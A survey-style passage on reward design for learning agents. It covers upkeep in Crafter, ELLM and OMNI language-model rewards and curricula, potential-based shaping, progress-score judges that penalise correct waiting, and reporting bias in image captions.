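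Imitation offers some evidence that footage preserves routine habits. *AI Finds A Way* describes VPT, a 2022 model that learned to play Minecraft by copying the actions in online videos and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It copied some long-term habits, such as taking a crafting table along when the player will need it later. Players have little reason to mention picking up a table, but the video shows them doing it. In one case, these habits weren't enough to overcome a misleading reward. The researchers suspected that a version specialised in the early game had a stronger grasp of basic gathering and toolmaking. That would be consistent with the general video collection containing too little basic play, though extra training on any subject tends to help with that subject.

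A more recent Minecraft agent, Mirror, learns from 2,946 hours of the VPT videos and then from its own play. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), it solves long tasks without rewards or records of expert actions. Skewed footage could still affect what Mirror learns to do.

In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) keep the reward and let people define it. A vision-language model searches recorded play for events that the designers have listed, and the agent learns from the labelled recordings. The experiments are early, and Schmid and Frosio acknowledge difficulties. A designer worried about upkeep could add eating and repairing to the list, but the model may not be able to recognise them on screen.

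## Upkeep and waiting in the survival game Crafter

Crafter is a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent can't last long without upkeep. Hafner (2021) introduced the game in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* and pointed out that in earlier test environments the player could often survive by doing nothing. Researchers have since used Crafter to test language-model rewards, including OMNI, in which a model judges which tasks are interesting.

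### The game and its own reward

The player has levels for health, food, water and rest. The last three run down over time, and the player restores them by eating cows or fruit, drinking from a lake, and sleeping where monsters can't attack. When any of the three reaches zero, the player starts losing health. An episode ends when the player runs out of health and dies, or after 10,000 steps.

Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood and drinking water to making an iron pickaxe. The agent gets +1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode, so only its first drink earns this reward. It also loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and gets 0.1 for each one it recovers. An agent that starts with nine health points and dies has lost 0.9 overall, before discounting, whether it died at step 100 or step 5,000. That is less than the reward for one achievement, so the game's own reward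 gives the agent very little direct incentive for upkeep.

Growing food takes the most patience. The player has to collect a sapling, plant it, protect it from monsters for hundreds of steps, and eat the fruit. The table shows the share of episodes in which agents and human experts completed some of the food and water achievements. Rainbow and DreamerV2 are reinforcement-learning methods that Hafner trained on the game's reward for a million steps.

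| Achievement | Random actions | Rainbow | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3% | 24.0% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Eat a cow | 0.4% | 26.1% | 17.1% | 89% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% | 94.2% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Eat the fruit | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |

Human experts planted saplings far less often than the trained agents, but they ate the fruit in one episode for every three in which they planted. For DreamerV2, the ratio was about one to 840. No language model supplied any of these rewards, so reporting bias can't be the cause. The game rewards planting immediately but gives no reward for guarding the sapling. If the fruit takes 500 steps to ripen, its one point is worth only 0.007 at planting time with a discount factor of 0.99. Many agents may also die or lose the sapling before they discover the fruit.

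Agents can still learn to guard plants without a direct reward for doing so. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent sometimes planted many saplings, defended them and ate the fruit.

### How ELLM pays for suggested goals

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used Crafter to test ELLM, a method in which a language model suggests the agent's goals. The agent gets no reward from the game during pretraining, so it is unlikely to be rewarded for anything the model never suggests.

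At each step, a program writes a caption of the agent's situation from the game's internal data. The caption lists the kinds of things in view, the items the agent carries, and any level below its maximum. If the food level is below 9, for example, the caption describes the agent as hungry. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, receives this caption with a list of eight permitted verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" It outputs short goals such as "chop tree".

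A second program then describes what the agent did, for example "eat cow". The reward is the similarity between this caption c and the closest suggested goal g, as measured by a smaller language model, provided that it exceeds a threshold T:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \, \text{similarity}(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Du and colleagues also made the game harder to explore by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with specific pairs of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, many of them absurd, such as "drink furnace". A language model with some common sense can steer the agent away from these.

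Before assigning rewards, ELLM removes every goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. An agent that has drunk once gets no reward for "drink water" until the next episode, even if it is dying of thirst. This filter is stricter than Motif's count term, which steeply reduced the reward for a repeated message but did not eliminate it.

### Which upkeep goals the model suggested

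Codex did suggest upkeep, but the prompt strongly influenced this. "Sleep", "eat" and "drink" are three of the prompt's eight verbs, and its worked examples contain seven goals, including "eat plant", "drink water" and "place plant". All seven were among the 15 different sensible goals that Codex suggested during training, and six were among the ten sensible goals that earned rewards, so at least two of the three goals related to food or water earned rewards. Du and colleagues don't give separate counts for eating, drinking and sleeping, so it isn't clear how often Codex suggested them or whether a "hungry" caption made it suggest food more often.

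The examples in the prompt may have weakened the link between need and goal. In the first, the goal is to eat a plant, although the caption doesn't mention hunger. In the second, the goal is to attack a cow, not eat it. A person wrote both examples, so if agents trained this way fight more than they eat, the prompt could be the cause. The captions also use the same words for an agent that has missed one meal and an agent about to starve.

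Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. This is its best-documented omission, though it has little to do with upkeep. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing knowledge of the game. Reporting bias could cause this omission if writers take the first tool for granted, but Minecraft guides presumably mention the pickaxe often. Nobody has compared Codex's suggestions with how often players write about each action.

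About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable, but nearly a third of the rewarded goals went against common sense. Codex's poor suggestions included "attack plant", the opposite of guarding a sapling. The check for success only tested whether the agent had tried the action in front of the right object, so an agent could earn a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, and presumably for trying to eat an unripe plant.

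The way people describe events affected the reward more directly when Du and colleagues replaced the second program with a captioning model trained partly on 847 human labels. Chopping grass yields a sapling, and people described the result ("You collected a sapling from the ground") without mentioning the chopping. The similarity check therefore missed the goal "chop grass" every time, and the agent got no reward for the first step towards growing food. People left out the action because the outcome was more worth mentioning. This resembles reporting bias, but it concerns how people word a description, not how often they write about an event. The agents still learned fairly well with these captions.

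### What the agents learned

ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty. An agent with a hand-written list of sensible goals and exact rewards unlocked about nine. Both this agent and the ELLM agents were rewarded only once per goal, so that rule can't explain the gap between six and nine. Better goals and more accurate rewards are more likely explanations.

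The agents typically learned to attack cows and place crafting tables, but not to make wood swords. When Du and colleagues removed the filter, agents repeated a small set of easy goals and explored little. The paper doesn't name those goals, but drinking could easily be one of them, since an agent beside a lake could drink repeatedly whether or not it was thirsty. Rewarding every drink might then cause agents that had neglected upkeep to drink when they didn't need to.

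These results don't show whether ELLM agents neglected their upkeep. An achievement counts once per episode, so an agent that drinks once and later dies of thirst gets the same credit as one that drinks regularly. Du and colleagues don't report the number of meals per episode or the cause of each death, which together would answer the question.

### When a longer life pays for upkeep

Whether the prospect of later rewards is enough to make an agent eat when meals earn nothing depends on the numbers. Take an invented game in which salient events pay 1 and happen with a chance of 0.1 at each step. Without upkeep, the agent dies after 50 steps. With it, the agent lives for 200 steps but spends a fifth of them eating and resting, which lowers its average reward to 0.08 per step. The expected returns are

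$$G_{\text{without}} = 0.1 \times \frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{with}} = 0.08 \times \frac{1-\gamma^{200}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the better choice changes with the discount factor and the length of the episode:

| Setting | Without upkeep | With upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| γ = 0.99, all episodes stop at step 50 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The two strategies break even at a discount factor of about 0.968. More generally, suppose upkeep takes a share u of the agent's time and neglect kills it after L steps. If upkeep lets it live for a very long time, upkeep pays when

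$$\gamma^{L} > u$$

Doubling the salient rewards doesn't make this agent any more likely to neglect upkeep, because their size cancels out. But the delay before neglect does harm matters a great deal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and starvation 300 steps away, upkeep is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 5% of the agent's time.

This calculation assumes that the agent commits to one strategy at the start, but a real agent can wait until it is hungry. Suppose the agent in the example is five steps from starving and one step spent eating gives it another 50 steps of life. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, eating is worth about 0.90 and carrying on without food is worth about 0.41. The return is therefore a fairly good training signal for upkeep that the agent can put off until the last minute. It is a much worse one for upkeep that has to start early, such as planting a sapling,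 because once the agent is starving it is too late to grow anything.

The need to survive also gives an agent no reason to do upkeep when the harm from neglect doesn't affect its reward. If neglect ruins a tool that only the next user needs, the agent loses no reward. Upkeep then lowers the agent's reward by a fifth at every discount factor, so a longer horizon doesn't make upkeep worthwhile.

Rewarding salient events every time they occur can cause a different problem. For example, an agent might find a den where fighting gives it a reward of 1 on every second step but kills it within 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 9.1, more than the 6.9 from living carefully. Rewarding such a fight only once removes most of the incentive. But the agent then eventually runs out of goals it can reach, and the reward no longer gives it a reason to stay alive.

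ELLM's discount factor was 0.99, which is high enough for an agent to learn some upkeep from the return, particularly early in an episode, when most goals have yet to be rewarded. Hafner's experiments without the game's reward hint at how much an agent might learn. Agents trained with two methods that reward novelty drank water in about half of their episodes, compared with 9.3% for agents acting at random. But those methods don't treat death as the end of the rewards, so their agents had less reason to survive and may have drunk mainly because drinking was new to them.

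### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers can add rewards without changing which behaviour is best, if the rewards take a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

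The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is that the discounted rewards cancel one another along the way. Over an episode of T steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect its starting state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists a final potential of zero as the only requirement for finite-length episodes. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, the only other added reward that is safe in general is a rescaling of the original.

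For upkeep, the potential could be 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. Ignoring discounting, each meal adds 1 to the reward and each return of hunger subtracts 1. The hundredth meal earns the same reward as the first, unlike in Motif or ELLM, and the agent can't increase its total reward by going hungry on purpose. This could help an agent discover the benefits of eating much sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with better guesses about the value of its actions.

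But potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so if neglecting upkeep is best under the original reward, it is still best after shaping. ELLM's first phase has no original reward, so every policy is equally good, and potential-based shaping would keep them equal. An added reward can teach the agent something there only if it is not potential-based.

Bonuses for events usually aren't potential-based. An agent that kills a zombie, walks away and comes back to kill another can return to much the same state with an extra point, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel that point along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about novelty bonuses, which can change the optimal policy and lead an agent to seek novelty instead of finishing its task.

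Rewarding each goal only once solves just part of the problem. One could treat the number of goals achieved so far as a potential, but the agent keeps those points when it dies, so the potential doesn't end at zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that one-time milestone bonuses can still change which course of action the agent prefers. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any bonus into a safe form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), at the last step of the episode the method subtracts everything the agent earned from the bonus. Applying this method to a skewed language-model reward would stop the skew from changing the optimal policy, though the skew could still mislead the agent during training.

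### Progress scores and correct waiting

Guarding a sapling looks like doing nothing, as do many useful steps in longer tasks. A robot may have to hold two glued parts together, and a program that operates a computer may have to wait for a file or check a setting before it changes anything. Many newer rewards for such tasks come from progress scores, which estimate how much of a task is complete.

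Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such evaluators, including current general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The evaluators' scores mostly tracked how much of the run had elapsed and were less sensitive to the actual state of the task. Three of the best general-purpose models also reported progress more often when the robot completed an action that didn't advance the task than when nothing happened. A reward with that flaw would favour a robot that keeps acting over one that waits.

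However, their main test can't show how the evaluators treat a correct wait. It measures whether the evaluators can tell if progress rose or fell from one second to the next, and it leaves out every second in which the true state stayed the same, so an answer of "no change" is always wrong.

Reward models often learn from successful demonstrations labelled by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. Such a model may keep raising the score when a robot gets stuck. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) marked stalls and setbacks in recordings of real robots, then trained their model to keep the score level during a stall and lower it after a setback. Across 40 simulated tasks, adding this model's reward to the task's own raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points.

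The correction also removes the reward for correct waiting. If a demonstration includes 30 seconds of holding glued parts together, labels based on time reward the holding, but a level score doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.99 and progress at 0.5, each step of holding even lowers the reward by 0.005. This should do little harm here, because Nie and colleagues keep the task's own reward and add the score in potential-based form. Training could still be slower if the robot gets no encouragement to keep holding.

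The risk is greater when a flat score counts as evidence of failure. *Robometer* (2026) flags a run as failed when predicted progress levels off or swings back and forth without reaching success, and *PROGRESSLM* (2026) proposes using stagnant progress to detect anomalies. Both methods would catch robots that are stuck, but they might also flag a robot that is waiting for good reason.

Several methods for computer tasks calculate progress from the state of the work. *ProCredit* (2026) measures progress as the share of final checks that the current state passes, so looking something up leaves the score unchanged. *ViStep-RL* (2026) likewise gives no reward for holding a record unchanged, and an agent makes no net progress by losing a verified result and then verifying it again. The score in *Tev* (2026) falls when the agent destroys completed work, which gives the agent a reason to protect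 that work. None of these methods rewards a harmless check or wait, or penalises one just for leaving the work unchanged.

Judges that rate single steps may be harsher. A prompt in *CUARewardBench* (2025) instructs the judge to mark unnecessary actions as redundant, and the judge in *PRO-CUA* (2026) must decide, before seeing the result, whether an action is non-redundant and useful. Carefully rechecking a setting could fail either test. The judge prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) calls for "visible progress" and allows waiting only while something is visibly progressing or loading. Waiting for an email reply would meet neither condition. *RLVP* (2026) recommends the safer rule of penalising a specific, verifiable action rather than the absence of progress.

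These risks follow from the prompts and definitions, and nobody seems to have measured how often they cause a wrong reward. Reporting bias isn't needed to explain them, because the designers defined progress as change. Language models may also be biased toward change themselves. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that models playing a group coordination game kept changing their answers more than people did, even when keeping the same answer could have helped. The study suggests that the models may associate change with progress, but it didn't test them as judges.

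Two recent benchmarks include tasks in which the agent should wait or do nothing. *SentinelBench* (2026) has 100 scenarios in which an agent must monitor a changing website and respond at the right moment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that test whether agents know when to act and when not to. Both appear to grade the agent's choices, not the accuracy of a progress score. No known test from 2025 or 2026 measures how accurately a progress score rates a correct wait, check or decision to do nothing. Researchers could build one from SentinelBench's scenarios by recording successful runs and comparing each wait's score with the score for acting too soon.

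## Language models as judges of which tasks are interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) deliberately use people's taste for a good story, which the rewards described so far would pick up only by accident. They have a language model decide which tasks a person would find interesting, and the agent mostly practises those. They argue that a model can judge this because people naturally write about what they find interesting or boring, so they treat uneven coverage in text as a guide to what is worth learning.

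### The trouble with learning progress

OMNI is a method for building a curriculum, which determines which tasks an agent practises and how often. Many automatic curricula choose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds. This steers the agent away from tasks it has mastered and tasks far beyond it, because its success rate isn't changing on either. But learning trivial variations also counts as progress, so an agent could go on learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways forever.

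Researchers have tried to exclude uninteresting tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents tend to find trivial behaviour that scores well. Zhang and colleagues consider interestingness too hard to define, so they leave the judgment to a language model trained on human writing.

In the main experiments, the environment rewards the agent for completing its assigned task, and the language model only influences how often each task comes up. Any bias the model has against dull skills would therefore give the agent too little practice at them.

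### How OMNI picks a task

The first step is to test the agent on every task at regular intervals and correct its success rate for luck:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{random}}}{1 - p_{\text{random}}}$$

If the agent succeeds 40% of the time and random actions succeed 20% of the time, p is 0.25. A running average of p gives the recent success rate, and a running average of that average gives a slower-moving one. Learning progress is the gap between the two, after a function f has stretched out the low rates:

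$$\text{progress} = \left| f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}) \right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1 - 2p)}$$

A gap between 10% and 20% counts about 13 times as much as one between 80% and 90%. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the agent also gets more practice at tasks it is forgetting. This suits routine skills, since the curriculum can drop a skill such as drinking once the agent does it reliably and return to it if the agent gets worse at it.

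GPT-3 then helps sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. The task with the highest success rate automatically counts as interesting. GPT-3 receives it as an example of what the agent can do well and labels which of the remaining tasks are boring. The unsorted task with the highest success rate then joins the interesting ones, and the process repeats until every task is sorted.

OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each task that GPT-3 labels boring by 0.001. Suppose "collect wood" and nine variations, from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood", all show the same learning progress. Without GPT-3's labels, each would get a tenth of the practice. If GPT-3 labels all nine variations boring, "collect wood" gets 99% of the practice.

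The prompt largely defines "interesting". In the first of its three worked examples, the agent can already collect wood. The sample answers reject collecting one, two or three pieces of wood and accept everything else, including collecting three drinks. The other two examples follow the same pattern. GPT-3 can do well by copying this pattern, without knowing much about what people like to write about, so reporting bias can't affect the main experiment much.

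### Results in games and a simulated kitchen

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues removed the survival requirement from Crafter, along with tasks such as sleeping and planting saplings. They classed the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks by changing the numbers, as in "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed by definition.

They also used BabyAI, a small grid world with written instructions such as "go to a red ball". Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, and GPT-4 was the judge. The table gives the median over ten runs and counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

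| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

OMNI agents even learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they rarely practised them. This is good evidence that the filter saved time, because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little extra training to collect two.

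OMNI's results with GPT-3 are limited evidence about human taste. OMNI did about as well as a version with hand-written labels of which tasks are interesting, but Zhang and colleagues wrote those labels themselves and didn't ask other people to rate the tasks. A simpler method that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions also matched GPT-3 in Crafter. GPT-3 did better only when the boring tasks included combinations, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The description of a combined task looks new, but an agent that can already do both parts has little to learn from it.

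Zhang and colleagues also ran OMNI in the original Crafter, with survival included. OMNI again beat both baselines, but they don't report how GPT-3 rated eating or sleeping, or how long the agents lived. They call the improvement statistically significant, but with only three runs per method, the exact version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.05.

The third environment, AI2-THOR, is a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 suggested three tasks at a time and wrote the conditions for success, so here it did help set the reward. OMNI agents learned 13 tasks, compared with two for learning progress and none for random choice. OMNI had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods used randomly generated tasks that were often far too hard.

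GPT-4's suggestions are better evidence of which tasks it judges interesting. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine. Hardly anyone would write about the last two, so a model asked for interesting tasks can still choose dull ones. GPT-4 may have chosen them because the prompt also asked for tasks that the agent could learn.

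### When the model misjudges the learner

In another Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks several names, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". GPT-3 labeled the synonyms boring, and most people would probably agree. But the agent had no knowledge of English, so it had to learn each name separately. Across all tasks, OMNI's advantage almost disappeared. Its agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the hand-written labels. When the team added this limitation to the prompt, GPT-3 labeled the synonyms interesting and the agents learned 393 tasks.

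GPT-3 made this mistake because it judged the tasks as if the learner already knew what a person knows, not because of reporting bias. The same assumption could still lead a model to pass over dull prerequisites, because people seldom write about skills that every reader has. Once the researchers found the problem, they fixed it by adding a sentence to the prompt, but a designer may not know which basic skills an agent lacks.

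### Environments written by the model

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let language models create the whole environment. One model is given a few similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures and proposes a new one. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the check for success. In a separate step, a model compares the task with its closest matches in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. If the agent, a small simulated robot, fails to learn the task, the model can revise the environment to make it easier.

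In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, while the second check rejected only one task. Most of the selection therefore happened when the model proposed tasks, which is when common themes in its training text seem most likely to matter.

Some of the proposals read like stories. One is a search-and-rescue mission in which the robot has to find a "person", actually a box, and bring it back to the entrance. In another, the robot clears a building site while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. Despite the dramatic settings, finding and carrying things are ordinary skills that an agent may well need later.

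The full system produced more varied tasks than a version without the requests for interesting ones. It also did better on a measure that counts only tasks that are solvable, solved and interesting. The second result is partly circular, because a language model also decides which tasks the measure counts as interesting. Faldor and colleagues had 50 participants assess whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their judgments agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. The participants did not assess whether the tasks were interesting.

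Each task also had its own specialist agent. Faldor and colleagues say they have no evidence of generalisation across tasks, so their results can't show whether practising the interesting tasks made an agent more capable overall.

### Choosing tasks for what they lead to

*OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* left the definition of interestingness to the model, and researchers still have no general formula for it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that break long tasks into parts, calls finding one an open question. Some later systems give the model more information about the learner. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), for example, models look at how the agents behave.

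Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, replace the question of interest with one about usefulness. They point out that OMNI doesn't consider how training on one task affects learning on others. Their method uses 256 goals in Craftax, an open-ended survival game. Before training, a language model estimates how much learning each goal would help with the others. The main score for practising a task m is

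$$\text{score}(m) = \text{progress}(m) \times \left[\, w(m) + \alpha\, D(m) \,\right]$$

where w(m) is the task's own importance, D(m) is its estimated benefit to tasks the agent hasn't yet mastered, and α sets the balance between them. The benefit can pass through several tasks. In an invented example, collecting wood helps with making a pickaxe with strength 0.8, and making a pickaxe helps with placing a furnace with strength 0.5. The chain then has a strength of 0.4, which the method can reduce further because the chain has two links.

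The full method also estimates whether the agent is ready for each task. Pappalardo and colleagues first gave the agent a single target and used the other goals only as practice. The table shows average success over five runs.

| Target | Learning progress only | With the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 wood | 0% | 17% |

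On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the model's estimates mainly made learning faster. The baseline was at a disadvantage in all of these tests because it had no information about which of the other 255 goals were relevant. When all the goals mattered equally, the estimates made little difference to an ordinary agent's final results. They helped more when the agent could use skills it had already learned, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

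The wood target shows why a dull variation can be worth practising. In its best run, the full method had the agent spend much of its time collecting smaller amounts of wood, and no version without the usefulness estimates reached the target of 64 pieces. OMNI's Crafter prompt teaches GPT-3 to reject this kind of task. Agents in Crafter did better when they skipped such repeats, but an agent that needs 64 pieces of wood may never succeed without practising on 32. Whether a repeat is a waste of time therefore depends on what the agent has to do later, and OMNI's prompt describes only what the agent can already do.

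### Whether models share people's taste

The most direct comparison of human and model judgments is *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person rated ten of 18 mathematics problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were adapted from them. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

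Mishra and colleagues compared the average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people, and was 0.72 between two halves of the human group. The best models thus predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did, although 18 problems is a small sample and the human figure could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.87.

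The models did much worse at reproducing how widely people's opinions vary. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model always rates it 50, the averages are identical but the distance is 20. Ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Of the single models, Mistral 7B, a small one, came closest to people at 12.4, while GPT-5 was at 21.2 and o3 at 21.9. A mix of ratings from four models reached 9.1, so a curriculum designer who wants a human range of tastes might do better with several models as judges than with one.

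The link between interest and difficulty is more worrying for a curriculum. Within each person's ratings, interest and difficulty had an average R² of 0.47. For the reasoning models it was about 0.9 or higher, and only two of the other models were below 0.80. Some of this gap may come from noise in individual people's ratings. But a judge that treats hard problems as interesting could undervalue easy prerequisites, even if its training text covered them well.

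Models also differed from people in their reasons for finding a problem interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, contribute to making a problem interesting. For each factor, participants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers per factor, even when asked 50 times.

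A final experiment is relevant to systems like OMNI-EPIC, where models judge tasks that models wrote. Thirty new participants rated mathematics problems written by three of the models, after the researchers had removed invalid ones. People found many of the problems interesting, but the models were poor at predicting which. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which could easily be chance. Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems didn't do so on these. The result is a reason to test OMNI-EPIC's judge against people, but it doesn't prove that the judge fails, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier and mathematics problems are very different from robot tasks.

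### Worth learning or worth reading about

Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case for trusting what people find interesting. People often sense that something will be useful long before they know what for, as when children pick up skills through play. If people write most about what they value, as Gordon and Van Durme suggested, a model trained on their writing could learn some of that sense.

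The opposing argument is that people write about what is worth reading about, which differs from what is worth practicing. Few people would read an article about collecting a 32nd piece of wood. A model might therefore recommend a rescue mission and neglect the steering practice it requires. The high correlation between interest and difficulty in the models' ratings is consistent with this concern, but the models may have learned it from competition rankings or later training rather than from reporting bias.

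The existing experiments can't settle the dispute. OMNI's improvement in Crafter comes mostly from rejecting near-duplicate tasks, which both sides would expect to help. Agreement between the models' judgments and people's can't settle it either, because people may also prefer tasks that make a good story.

A direct test would measure how useful each task turns out to be. Researchers could train some agents with task m in the curriculum and others without it, give both groups the same total amount of practice, and compare their success P on every other task t:

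$$U(m) = \sum_{t \neq m} \left[ P_{\text{with } m}(t) - P_{\text{without } m}(t) \right]$$

As with NetHack's messages, the test is whether a task's reporting rate predicts a language model's interest rating when usefulness, difficulty and description length are held constant. If it does, the ratings partly reflect what reads well. Testing all 256 Craftax goals with five runs each would take 1,285 training runs, but a few dozen well-chosen goals might be enough.

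No published study appears to have compared a task's judged interest with its measured usefulness. Pappalardo and colleagues come closest, but they asked their model only about usefulness and didn't include a curriculum based on interest. An easy first step would be to have the same model rate how interesting each of their 256 goals is, then check which useful goals get low ratings.

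## What image captions leave out

Caption writers leave things out for much the same reasons as other writers, but the effect on a vision-language model may be different. Text that leaves out meals can mislead a model about how often people eat, while captions that leave out positions and numbers can make it unable to locate or count things in a picture. Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of missing content: position, number, absence and time.

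### Why caption writers skip these things

Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" would suggest that the arrangement matters, and it wouldn't be clear whose left the writer meant. Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six, and few readers care about the exact number. A caption for a picture of a dog and a cat doesn't mention that there are no parrots. A caption for a boy throwing a ball doesn't add that the ball will fall, because everyone knows it will.

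To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections for words such as "left of", "before" and "not". LAION-2B has about two billion captions from the web, COCO's captions come from paid workers, and the other two collections are the training data of the open models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. Many hits were irrelevant ("jeans under $25" isn't about position), so they checked 100 hits of each type by hand and estimated the true share of captions:

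| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. But 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million, so this content is rare only relative to the rest.

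The negation figure is rough because the search covered only "not" and "n't", so it would miss phrases like "a shirt with no logos". *Not Just What's There* (2026) also describes negation as rare, citing a figure of at most 0.7% of captions before any check for relevance. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions with negation often don't match their pictures.

A low share of captions mentioning some kind of information shows reporting bias only if the pictures contain that information. Almost any picture with two objects has a spatial relation to describe, and every picture lacks something that a caption could mention as absent. The evidence is less clear for numbers because, although most counts in the captions are of two things, Kamath and colleagues noted that pictures with more than two of the same thing are also less common.

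### Four tests

In each test, a model must choose the right caption for a picture. The position test has 412 pictures of two household objects, with one on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. The counting test has 507 pictures of 2 to 10 things. The negation test has 800 pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of which is true. The time test has 200 pictures, and the model must choose whether each shows the moment before or after an event.

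CLIP models score each caption by its similarity to the picture, as a similarity reward does, and choose the caption with the highest score. The other models in the table can answer questions by generating text.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 11.1% | 25% | 50% |
| CLIP, five sizes | 26–31% | 43–64% | 12–13% | 52–59% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
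| Molmo (7B-D) | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Human experts scored an estimated 100% on all four. CLIP's counting score may overstate its ability, because the test pictures came from LAION, which CLIP was trained on.

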